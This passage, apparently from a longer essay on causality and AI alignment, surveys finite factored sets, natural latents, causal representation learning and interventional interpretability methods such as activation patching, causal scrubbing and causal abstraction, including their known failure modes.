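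This is a reasonable answer for a designer who controls the whole architecture, but it does not settle how Emmy should choose. It also gives up the gains Yudkowsky wanted, because the current state is fixed in the planning world. Holtman's agent would presumably take both boxes, since their contents are part of that state. He might not mind, since he describes his designs as having deliberately flawed decision theories. The answer is less useful for systems that learn to plan during training, where no engineer draws the planning world.

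### Models that mistake their own actions for evidence

The difference between conditioning and intervening also causes problems in systems that have no decision theory. Pedro Ortega, who co-wrote the first paper on incentives, and colleagues at DeepMind described the problem in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021). A *sequence model*, such as a language model, learns to predict the next item in a sequence from those before it. If the sequences record what people did and saw, the model can also act by generating the next action and continuing from there.

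Suppose that a prize is equally likely to be in the left or the right box, and a model is trained on records of experts who knew where it was and opened the correct box 90% of the time. The records don't show what the experts knew. When the model acts alone, it opens each box half the time. But once it has chosen the left box, it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if an expert had made it, and predicts a prize there with probability 0.9. The true probability is 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call such errors "auto-suggestive delusions".

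The correction is easy to write down. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes next. A model that conditions on its own action updates its beliefs in proportion to

P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a).

A model that treats its action as an intervention leaves out the middle factor, because its choice did not depend on θ, but it still learns from o. Ortega and colleagues show that a model can be trained to treat actions either way. It learns to condition on actions if it is trained on sequences that contain the expert's own actions. If the model acts and the expert only indicates what the right action would have been at each point, it learns to treat its actions as interventions.

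Christiano's rule gives the same result, because an agent that conditions on its real inputs takes into account that θ was not among them. Both sides would therefore remove the middle factor in this case. This is difficult in practice because an ordinary sequence model has no marker for which actions were its own and cannot learn the distinction from the experts' records.

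## Who chooses the variables? Attempts to replace Pearl's graphs

Someone has to choose the variables before drawing a causal graph. The barometer example started with a pressure, a needle and a storm, and the procedure for discovering agents started with variables such as the mouse's position. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, objects that Pearl's method depends heavily on this choice. Pearl showed that the pattern of correlations among variables can sometimes reveal which of them come first. Garrabrant replies that the conclusion also depends on how someone has divided the world into variables, so a person can reason correctly and still be using the wrong variables.

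### One intervention, two results

Total cholesterol is the usual example of a badly chosen variable. Suppose that LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease, HDL cholesterol lowers it, and a made-up risk score equals LDL minus HDL. A diet that results in 150 LDL and 50 HDL gives a score of 100, while one that results in 110 LDL and 90 HDL gives a score of 20. Both diets set total cholesterol to 200, so the intervention do(total = 200) has no single effect. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* cites a 2004 paper by Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines for this ambiguity, and notes that it would remain in an experiment with no confounding or random error.

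Philosophers call this the problem of variable choice. Woodward accepts that different variables can lead to different causal conclusions and proposes criteria for choosing better ones within the interventionist account. People often explain events by high-level features, such as a criminal's anger, but Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that interventionism does not pick out the right level, and favours explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are almost empty.

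Garrabrant came to the problem from mathematics and does not cite Woodward. One way to avoid choosing variables is to consider every variable that can be defined on a set of possible outcomes. Many of these are functions of one another, and causal graphs represent such variables badly.

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, prove this with an average. Let E be the list of energies of all the particles in a gas, A their average, and T a noisy thermometer reading that depends on A. Three facts hold:

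- Once A is known, E gives no further information about T.
- Once E is known, A gives no further information about T, because E already determines A.
- E and A together do give information about T.

No causal graph can represent all three facts through d-separation, because any graph that represents the first two also implies that T is independent of E and A together. The obvious graph, E → A → T, does not represent the second fact.

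This is a smaller problem for the incentive tests than for causal discovery. If two variables are d-separated in a correct graph, they are independent, so a designer can still rule incentives out. The graph fails to show some other independences, which matter to someone trying to infer the graph from data.

### Sets in place of graphs

Garrabrant's alternative starts with a finite set of possible outcomes and no variables. Take the four strings of two bits: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The theory then builds up as follows:

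1. A *partition* divides the outcomes into groups that do not overlap. It works like a variable, or a question about the outcome. Let X be the first bit, Y the second bit, and Z the answer to "do the bits differ?", with 1 for yes.
2. A *factorisation* is a set of partitions such that picking one group from each always leaves exactly one outcome. X and Y form a factorisation, but so do X and Z, since a first bit of 1 and differing bits leave only 10. Y and Z form a third. The partitions in a factorisation are its *factors*, and a *finite factored set* is a finite set with a factorisation.
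3. The *history* of a partition is the smallest set of factors from which one can work out its value. If the factors are X and Z, the history of X is {X} and the history of Y is {X, Z}.
4. Two partitions are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common.
5. One partition is *before* another if its history is contained in the other's, and *strictly before* if the other's history is also larger.

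In the talk transcript *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant illustrates these ideas with the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die by fixed rules. The factors are the cells of the starting grid. The history of a cell after one step consists of nine starting cells, and two later cells are orthogonal if they don't depend on any of the same starting cells.

Conditional independence requires a conditional version of history, because learning something can connect factors that were separate. If two coins land independently and someone learns that they match, seeing one is enough to know the other. The history of X given an event C is the smallest set of factors that determines X within C and whose values C does not link to those of the remaining factors. Given that the coins match, the history of each coin includes both. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for every value z of Z,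 their histories given Z = z share no factors.

The *fundamental theorem* says that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if

P(x, z) P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) P(z)

for all values x, y and z, under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. This is the counterpart of the theorem that d-separation in a graph matches conditional independence. To prove it, Garrabrant represents each event as a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors' values, and uses the fact that polynomials factorise in only one way.

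In the discussion of the talk, Paul Christiano described factored sets in more familiar terms: they keep the independent noise terms of a structural causal model, but the functions no longer have to follow a graph. He considered the contrast between sets and variables something of a distraction, though Garrabrant thought that the graph stops being useful once one is working inside the theory.

### A direction from two variables

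Suppose that X is 1 with probability 0.3, that Z is independently 1 with probability 0.1, and that Y = X XOR Z, which means that Y is 1 when exactly one of X and Z is 1. A researcher who sees only X and Y finds these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| X = 1 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

X and Y are correlated, but the graphs X → Y and Y → X fit the table equally well. Garrabrant's method also includes X XOR Y, which is a partition like any other and here equals Z. Z is independent of X, because it is 1 with probability 0.07/0.7 = 0.1 when X = 0 and 0.03/0.3 = 0.1 when X = 1. But Z is not independent of Y, because it is 1 with probability 0.03/0.66 ≈ 0.05 when Y = 0 and 0.07/0.34 ≈ 0.21 when Y = 1.

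If the independence of X and Z reflects orthogonality, X has to be before Y. Write H(X) for the history of X.

1. Anyone who knows Y and Z can work out X, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(Z).
2. H(X) and H(Z) have no factor in common, so all of H(X) is in H(Y).
3. By the same argument with X and Z exchanged, all of H(Z) is in H(Y).
4. Z can take either value, so H(Z) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X), so X is strictly before Y.

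The proof covers models with hidden factors as well.

Garrabrant also draws a conclusion about concepts, using an example adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is blue or green and, independently, 0 or 1. One could instead call it "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" otherwise. If the probabilities are like those above, colour comes before grueness, which gives a formal sense in which colour is the more basic concept.

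### Is the independence an accident?

The fundamental theorem concerns every distribution that a factored set allows, but a researcher has only one. Inference from that distribution therefore assumes that any independence in the data is not a coincidence.

The forum user cousin_it tested this assumption in the discussion of the talk. Let X be "taller than the median" and Y "older than the median", so that each has probability 1/2. Suppose that 40% of people are both, 40% are neither, 10% are only taller and 10% are only older. X and Y then differ for 20% of people whether X is true or false, so X is independent of X XOR Y. The same is true of Y. By the argument above, height and age must each be strictly before the other, which is impossible, so no factored set fits. Garrabrant answered that probabilities of exactly 1/2 are a special case, in which symmetry creates independences that have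 nothing to do with factors.

Fair coins cause a similar problem, because the XOR of two fair, independent coins is independent of each of them. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this independence is a coincidence of the exact probabilities, since a slight bias removes it. (They bias the first coin, but the XOR stays independent of the first coin unless the second is biased.) Garrabrant had also hoped to use factored sets to find "logical causality" among mathematical claims, which would help with logical counterfactuals. The 2021 paper describes having four equally likely outcomes, as with two fair coins, as a major obstacle to this because it would probably happen often.

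Outside such cases the assumption has a reasonable defence. An independence is an equation between polynomials in the factors' probabilities, so if it holds throughout even a small region of probabilities, it holds for all of them. If an independence does not come from the factors, then almost any small change in the probabilities will destroy it. In the table above, a process in which Y produced X would need finely tuned error rates, about 0.05 when Y = 0 and 0.21 when Y = 1, to make X independent of X XOR Y, whereas the process that starts from X and Z needs no tuning.

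But cousin_it noticed that ordinary causation from X to Y needs tuning as well. Suppose X is owning a car on Monday and Y is owning one on Tuesday. X affects Y, but X is independent of X XOR Y only if people without cars acquire them at exactly the rate at which owners lose them. If X XOR Y were 1 with probability 0.2 when X = 1 and 0.1 when X = 0, the method would no longer put X before Y. Garrabrant agreed that the inference runs only one way. The example shows that it is sometimes possible to infer an order from two variables, but most causal pairs will not have the symmetry this requires.

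People who use graphs can also infer which of two variables is the cause if they make assumptions about noise. Another commenter mentioned a textbook method for numerical variables, in which X is probably the cause if Y minus some multiple of X is independent of X. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens for two binary variables. In *Flagpoles anyone?*, Woodward (2022) discusses how machine learning researchers infer causal direction from observational data, and emphasises the independence and invariance assumptions involved.

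### What "before" means

The barometer example shows that one variable can be "before" another without causing it. Suppose the needle always matches the pressure, and a storm comes when the pressure is low, except that independent noise reverses the outcome one time in ten. If low pressure has probability 0.3, the needle and the storm have exactly the probabilities in the table. The needle is then "before" the storm, even though moving the needle doesn't affect the weather.

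In a similar case from cousin_it, Bob looks inside ten envelopes and then tells Alice what is in three of them. Her knowledge depends on three envelopes and his on ten, so hers counts as before his, although she got it from him. Garrabrant broadly endorsed one reply, which was that if Alice's knowledge is perfect in every possible world, nobody can change it without changing the envelopes' contents. If she might mishear, her errors depend on a further factor, and her knowledge no longer counts as before his.

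Garrabrant said that such cases are part of why he speaks of time rather than causality. When asked what a scientist could conclude from knowing that one variable is before another, he began, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." He suggested, among other things, that if X is before Y, anything orthogonal to Y, and so useless for learning about Y, is also useless for learning about X.

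This rests on a different view of what a variable is, which Garrabrant calls "variable non-realism" in the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (Filan, 2021). On this view, a variable is nothing more than the information in it, so if two variables are exact copies, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third one depends on.

Researchers who study incentives need to distinguish between variables that always have the same value. In Everitt and colleagues' two models of D, W and U, W always equals the decision D, but the agent has an incentive to control W only in the model where utility depends on W itself. On Garrabrant's view, W and D are the same variable unless the set of outcomes includes some in which they differ. To tell the two models apart, a designer has to include those outcomes, which are the results of interventions.

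Factored sets have a partial substitute for interventions, which is to take the values of some factors from one outcome and the rest from another. This works for X and Z in the example, but not for Y. Starting from 00, one could make Y equal 1 by changing either X or Z, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. Pearl's do(Y = 1) would leave X unchanged. Garrabrant calls a partition *counterfactable* if its value determines the value of every factor in its history, and suggests that this explains why some counterfactuals seem clear and others don't. If LDL and HDL are the factors, the definition correctly excludes total cholesterol. A weaker definition allows for diseases that depend only on the total, since it then doesn't matter how the total comes about.

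### Agents that predict themselves

Garrabrant developed factored sets mainly to model embedded agents like Emmy. What such an agent expects to happen affects its choice, and its choice affects what happens. If what happens also affects the expectation, the arrows form a loop, which Pearl's graphs do not allow.

The proposed solution treats the expectation as a less detailed version of the real result. The full result determines the expectation, so the expectation's history can't be larger than the result's. The expectation can therefore come before the decision, and the decision before the full result. Filan objected that guesses can be wrong, in which case an agent's expectation is not a function of what really happens. Garrabrant agreed but answered that a high-level model can still treat the relationship as exact. Such a model leaves out the agent's errors, which safety researchers often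 want to study.

Garrabrant would model Newcomb's problem more simply, with a single variable for what the agent does. That variable affects both the prediction and the choice, much as the output of the decision procedure does for Yudkowsky and Soares. A loop appears only when the agent can also simulate the predictor.

The 2021 paper also defines when an agent *observes* an event. Let A be the agent's options, E an event and W everything the agent cares about. The agent observes E if A is orthogonal to whether E happens, and A is orthogonal to W given that E does not happen. The agent can then safely assume E, because its choice neither affects E nor matters when E does not happen. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can see the million but does not observe it in this sense, because its choice affects whether the money is there.

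These definitions capture something that an information link in an influence diagram misses, since the link shows only that the agent sees the money. But they apply only once somebody has supplied the factors. Garrabrant said that many of the applications he found most exciting involve using factored sets to model a situation, rather than inferring a factored set from data. The modeller then has to choose the factors, much as Pearl's users choose variables.

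### Factored space models

The 2024 paper restates the theory in standard probability terms, using variables instead of partitions. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that factored space models can represent every pattern of independence that a causal graph can represent exactly, as well as others that no graph can. To convert a graph, they give each variable one factor for every combination of its parents' values. The sprinkler graph gets three factors: whether the sprinkler is on, the state of the grass if it is on, and the state of the grass if it is off.

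The converted model should not be used to answer counterfactual questions. Because its last two factors are independent, the model implies a probability of 1/10 that a patch healthy with the sprinkler on would also have been healthy with it off. The two earlier sprinkler models, which fit the same experiments, gave 0 and 1/9.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a theory covering several levels of abstraction might help us understand agents, and they cite *Agent Incentives* and *Discovering Agents* for the idea of a system whose actions result from its model of their consequences. They also cite Dennett, but not the philosophical literature on variable choice. They don't apply the theory to agents, and their theorems cover only discrete variables. In 2021 Garrabrant did not know whether any general procedure could determine what order follows from a list of orthogonality facts.

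Work on the theory has continued on a small scale. LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page lists several posts on infinite versions. It also lists *A Theory of Structural Independence*, which Matthias Mayer, a co-author of the 2024 paper, posted in July 2025. One reader of Garrabrant's talk said they had thought about factored sets for a year or two and still went back to Pearl's diagrams.

### Wentworth's shared concepts

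John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, also wanted a theory of abstraction, but at first he kept the graphs. In 2019 he proposed representing computations as causal diagrams with symmetry. A program that finds the factorial of n by multiplying n by the factorial of n – 1 unfolds into a chain of multiplications, and the diagram for n contains a copy of the diagram for n – 1. A short rule can therefore describe a diagram of any length. One can also ask what the program would have returned if someone had changed an intermediate result. Wentworth wanted to know when a simplified map gives the same answer to such a question as the territory it describes. He called this the core problem of embedded agency.

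His later work with David Lorell sets interventions aside. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents who make identical predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. They ask when one agent can be sure that the other's latents contain its own. For two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, a latent L is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

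- *Mediation*: given L, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines L, and so does X₂ alone.

Two long series of tosses of the same bent coin approximately satisfy both conditions if L is the coin's bias. Once the bias is known, the first series does not help predict the second, and either series alone is enough to estimate the bias closely.

The central theorem has a short proof in the exact case. Suppose the first agent's latent L is redundant, meaning it can be calculated from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the second agent's latent M mediates between X₁ and X₂. Given M, the two results for L are independent, but they are always equal. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so M determines L. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and the agents can translate between them. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further assumptions,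 no weaker conditions guarantee a translation.

Neither condition specifies which variable causes which. Wentworth favored the new framework because, he said, it unified his earlier results on abstraction and, unlike them, handled approximation well. He and Lorell later described an earlier paper on natural latents as mediocre. It had used a weaker, *stochastic* form of redundancy, in which X₁ need not determine L as long as X₂ would add no further information about L. They had chosen this form because it was more general, but said in their account of the revision that it added a confusing caveat to every result. The September 2025 version uses the deterministic form given above.

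Some variables have no natural latent. X and Y in the table have none, because every combination of their values can occur. This means only a constant can be worked out both from X alone and from Y alone, and conditioning on a constant doesn't make X and Y independent. *Natural Latents* presents the conditions as a first step, and notes that agents would still have to find out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

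The theory also can't replace causal models for questions about control. If two barometers are always accurate, the pressure is a natural latent, but so is the position of either needle, because all three contain the same information. The conditions for a natural latent don't show that pushing one needle would leave the other where it was.

### The reply from Pearl's side

Researchers who keep Pearl's framework can treat the choice of variables as a problem to solve within it. In *causal representation learning*, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues surveyed in 2021, researchers try to learn both the variables and the graph from raw data, for example by inferring the positions of objects from the pixels of a video.

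Observation alone generally can't show which variables are the right ones. Suppose two hidden quantities, A and B, are independent and each follows the standard bell curve. Then (A + B)/√2 and (A – B)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve, so no amount of observational data can show which pair is the right one. An intervention that changes only A can show this, because it changes both variables in the second pair. Other assumptions may also help. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) shows that badly defined variables can mislead standard causal discovery methods, and uses a representation in terms of independent components to detect such variables.

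Modellers can also justify a choice of variables by the interventions they are able to make. The forum post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* raises Garrabrant's objection against *Discovering Agents*, whose procedure takes convenient high-level variables for granted. Its answer comes from a 2017 paper by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues. Let τ translate detailed values into high-level ones, and let ω translate a detailed intervention i into a high-level one. The high-level model is acceptable if

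τ(P under do(i)) = P′ under do(ω(i))

for every allowed i, where P and P′ are the probabilities in the detailed and the high-level model. Every high-level intervention must also correspond to at least one detailed intervention that somebody could carry out. Total cholesterol fails because the two diets translate into the same high-level intervention but lead to different risks.

This is an early form of causal abstraction. It keeps the two levels in separate models, so no single graph has to contain both the gas particles and their average. The post also brought the philosophers' problem into alignment research, though indirectly. It took the cholesterol example from Rubenstein and colleagues, but Spirtes and Scheines had already discussed it in 2004.

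This answer leads to a regress, since one has to trust the detailed model first. The post suggests ending the regress at physics or at the computation itself. This is easier for AI than for medicine, because engineers have a complete record of the calculations a network performs. One commenter still thought the problem was a main reason why Pearl's framework would probably not suit a mathematical theory of agency. Another replied that any statement of the form "if X were the case" is equally ambiguous in every framework.

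Philosophers and statisticians have made similar arguments for relying on what modellers can do. Rice, in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, defends choosing variables partly by what scientists can measure and model. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, start with a plain table of actions and probable outcomes. They then examine which further assumptions would justify treating the actions as interventions.

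The reply works well for variables that a designer controls directly, such as a reward function or a stop button. It is less convincing for the "influenced opinions" in the recommender diagram. A system might bring users to the same measured opinion with one alarming post or a year of mild ones, and those users might then click very differently. If so, the variable has the same problem as total cholesterol, and the designer would have to split it before asking whether the system has an incentive to control it.

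## Interventions inside neural networks

A trained neural network is a causal system, and researchers can change any part of it. The network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and each intermediate number, called an *activation*, is a known function of earlier values. It therefore fits the definition of a structural causal model, with the input serving as the noise terms. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect*, "the compute graph is the causal graph".

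Researchers who intervene inside neural networks don't have to draw an agent, label its decisions or guess at the causal arrows. But the network's graph is enormous, and its parts have no obvious meaning. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find out what those parts compute. It appeals to alignment researchers because two systems can give the same answer for different reasons, and examining their internal workings may reveal the difference.

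### Tracing an effect through a network

An older method for studying a network trains a second, simpler model, called a *probe*, to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. A probe can find information that the network never uses. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) instead used *causal mediation analysis*, a method from medical statistics. If a drug causes headaches, patients may take aspirin, which has its own effect on their health. The method separates the part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin from the rest. Vig and colleagues treated a change of wording as the drug and a component of the network as the aspirin.

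They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the words "The nurse said that". It assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. The analysis then has three parts:

1. *Total effect.* Replace "nurse" with "man". The probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1, so the effect is 13.1/0.14 – 1 ≈ 93.
2. *Indirect effect.* Keep "nurse", but set one component to the value it had when the sentence said "man". Any change in the ratio has passed through that component.
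3. *Direct effect.* Use "man", but hold the component at the value it had with "nurse". Any change has gone by other routes.

The indirect effect combines one input with a value that a variable would take under another input, as the definition of an instrumental control incentive does. Nobody can observe this cross-world quantity in patients. In a neural network, a researcher can compute it by running the network on both sentences, then running it again on one sentence with an internal value copied from the other. Vig and colleagues make this point, citing Holland, who called the impossibility of seeing both outcomes the "fundamental problem of causal inference". The statisticians' objection to cross-world counterfactuals therefore doesn't apply to questions about the network itself, though it still applies to questions about the people the network affects.

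The effects were concentrated in a few *attention heads*, the components that move information between words. The small version of GPT-2 has 144 of them, and in a test with pronouns, changing 10 had as much effect as changing all 144. A network with random weights showed no such pattern.

Copying activations from one run to another is now called *activation patching*. Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version called *causal tracing* to look for the places where a language model stores facts. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes its three runs, illustrated here with the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of":

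1. In the *clean run*, record the activations and the probability of "baseball".
2. In the *corrupted run*, add random noise to the player's name, so that the probability falls.
3. In the *restored run*, keep the noise but put back one activation from the clean run. If the probability recovers, that activation carries much of what the network needs.

The method pointed to the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues then edited the network's weights in various places to change its answer, and edits at that same location worked best. They concluded that they understood where and how the network stores facts. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that changing one place is enough to change the answer. It does not show that the fact was stored only there. A later version of the editing method could change up to 10,000 facts.

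By 2024 these techniques were common, but researchers did not share standards for judging them. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues criticized most studies for inventing their own tests and proposed mediation analysis as a shared foundation.

### From components to algorithms

Mediation analysis shows which components carry an effect, but not what they compute. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for testing whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a causal model, guesses which parts of the network correspond to the model's variables, and checks the guess with *interchange interventions*.

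Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. In a tiny version, the output is the sum of two hidden units, h₁ and h₂. The researcher does not know that h₁ = x + y and h₂ = z.

1. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z, and that h₁ holds S.
2. On the input (1, 2, 3), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), h₁ is 9.
3. In the algorithm, setting S to 9 while z stays at 3 gives 12.
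4. In the network, running (1, 2, 3) again with h₁ overwritten by 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12, as predicted.

A second network has h₁ = x and h₂ = y + z. It also adds correctly, so no test on ordinary sums could distinguish it from the first. But the same intervention overwrites h₁ with 4 and gives 4 + 5 = 9, which refutes the hypothesis.

A wrong guess can pass a single test. If the researcher had guessed that h₂ holds S in the second network, the swap would have given 1 + 11 = 12, the predicted number, because x and z happen to differ by the same amount between the two inputs. With (4, 5, 9) as the second input, the prediction is still 12 but the network gives 15. For single-digit numbers, there are a million input pairs to check. The share of tests in which the network and algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. If they agree on every pair, and on the corresponding tests for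 z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, in much the same sense that Rubenstein and colleagues gave the idea in 2017.

Geiger and colleagues applied this method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined "every", "no" and "not" in awkward ways. A network based on Google's BERT got 88% right and partly followed the structure of a logical algorithm for the task. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

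At first the method assumed that each variable has its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Their *distributed alignment search* rotates the axes until swapping coordinates along some of the new directions gives the outputs the algorithm predicts. The search learns only the rotation and leaves the network's weights fixed. The theory paper *Causal Abstraction* (2023), published in a journal as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), covers these distributed variables and approximate matches, and offers the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

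This group knew some of the philosophical literature. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which describes how to train a network to have a chosen causal structure, cites Hitchcock for the idea that having such a structure means satisfying a set of counterfactuals about interventions. The formal definitions come from Pearl and other computer scientists.

### Causal scrubbing

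An interchange intervention should change the output in a predicted way. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, instead makes every change that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is right. In the first adding network, a researcher could replace the value of h₁ on (1, 2, 3) with its value on (2, 1, 8). Both values are 3, so the output stays at 6. In the second network, the same replacement would change h₁ from 1 to 2, and the output would become 7.

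The full procedure starts at the output and works backwards:

1. If the hypothesis links a component to a variable, choose another input at random on which that variable has the same value, and use the component's activation from there.
2. If the hypothesis treats a component as irrelevant, use its activation from any input.
3. Do the same for everything that feeds into the important components, then measure how much of the network's performance survives.

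Many researchers had tested whether a component matters by setting its output to zero. Redwood Research objects that this tests a different claim, because a network may need the output to stay within its usual range even if the information in it is irrelevant, and zero may lie outside that range. It also criticises the noise used in causal tracing, which can put the network in an unusual state, or have no effect if the activations are much larger than the noise.

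The results were discouraging. One test concerned *induction*, in which a network completes repeated sequences. After seeing "A B", for example, it predicts B after the next A. A simple explanation of how a two-layer network does this recovered only 35% of its performance, though adding more pathways to the explanation raised the figure to 86%. For a network that checks whether brackets are balanced, two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84%, but combining them into a more specific one lowered the score to 72%. The method can also miss errors in an explanation because it cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

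Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that these negative results were the work's main contribution and led the team to abandon interpretability a few months afterwards. Shlegeris doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of networks larger than toy models, and wants researchers to judge their techniques by performance on practical tasks. In the same discussion, another commenter pointed out that causal scrubbing had worked on several small models. One co-author also regretted having been too sure of what the percentages meant. At 35%, the simple account of induction is incomplete, but it could still be useful, because nobody had established how high a score an explanation needs to be useful for safety.

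### When other parts compensate

Removing a component is informative only if the rest of the network behaves as before. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer. Often a later attention layer contributed more than usual. Some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the answer's lost score. An earlier team had attributed similar behaviour to *dropout*, a training method that switches parts off at random, but this model had been trained without it.

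In their toy version, y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. The backup f is 0 when x = u and equals u otherwise. If u is 5, then x = 5, f = 0 and y = 5. Setting x to 0 makes f equal 5, so y is still 5. The total effect of removing x is therefore zero, even though x supplied the whole answer. If one holds f at 0 while removing x, y falls to 0.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has long criticised *modularity*, the assumption that one can change each causal relationship in a system without changing the others. Her best-known counterexample is a carburettor, in which the shape of one chamber helps determine several relationships. Strictly speaking, the compensation in a neural network does not violate modularity, because setting x to 0 changes the value of f only by changing its input, and the rule for f stays the same.

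Her criticism does apply to the simplified accounts that researchers want. For example, a researcher might describe a network as retrieving a fact in one layer and passing it on through later layers. If the first layer is removed and a later one starts retrieving the fact, then at this level of description, changing one part has changed how another works. To keep its parts separate, the description would have to include the later layer's ability to act as a backup.

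McGrath and colleagues ran into the problem while trying to automate the removal of components, and they don't mention Cartwright or modularity. To decide which component is responsible for an answer, they suggest using Joseph Halpern's theory of *actual causality*, which deals with cases such as a second assassin who would have fired if the first had missed. They also point out that compensation is usually incomplete, so automated searches still pick up some signal.

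### States that never occur naturally

Patching can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with simple geometry in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. With enough swaps, this happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

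They tested three popular methods, including distributed alignment search, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. The methods' conclusions may still be correct. Some changes are harmless because they have no effect on later layers. Others activate a pathway that the network does not normally use, which may produce exactly the output that the researcher predicted. Such an intervention violates Woodward's condition that an intervention must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable in question.

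Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a related "interpretability illusion" in 2023. A swap along a learned direction can change the output by a route that the network doesn't use. This happens when the swap combines activity that has no effect on the output with a part of the network that normally never varies. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues wrote a reply, and Geiger co-wrote both papers.

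Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty during the search to keep altered activations close to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy, and they present it as a first step. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score AI outputs in training, automatically flags an altered activation that lies more than two standard deviations from normal, and treats it as suspect if the resulting effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in scores. This is only a reason to look more closely, because a genuine effect may be just as large. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability claims by Pearl's three levels and warns that a measured effect may reflect the intervention procedure itself.

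### Can any network match any algorithm?

A more fundamental objection is that the translation between a network and an algorithm can itself perform a step that the test attributes to the network. Suppose a layer has two neurons, n₁ = x + y + z and n₂ = x + y – z. The output copies n₁, and n₂ is unused, so the network has already finished the sum at this layer. But a researcher can define a = (n₁ + n₂)/2, which equals x + y, and b = (n₁ – n₂)/2, which equals z. On (1, 2, 3), a and b are both 3. Replacing a with 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), and translating back gives n₁ = 9 + 3 = 12. The test succeeds for every pair of inputs, although x + y is added to z in the translation and not in any later part of the network.

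Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a far more general result. If the translation can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
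- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to line up with the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, a complicated enough translation can recover the whole input from a layer, compute what the algorithm would do, and set the layer to a state that makes the network do the same.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than their theorem by including networks that could not do the task. The network reads a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and it has to name Juana as the recipient. They tested an algorithm for this task on the Pythia language models, and only the larger models had learned the task. With a non-linear translation, even untrained networks with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. With a linear translation, only the fully trained network came close to that accuracy.

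The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument in 1988. He claimed that, under a loose enough notion of implementation, every ordinary physical object runs every simple program. Sutter and colleagues, who do not cite Putnam, compare their result to an unresolved dispute over probes. Critics in that dispute worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network had encoded.

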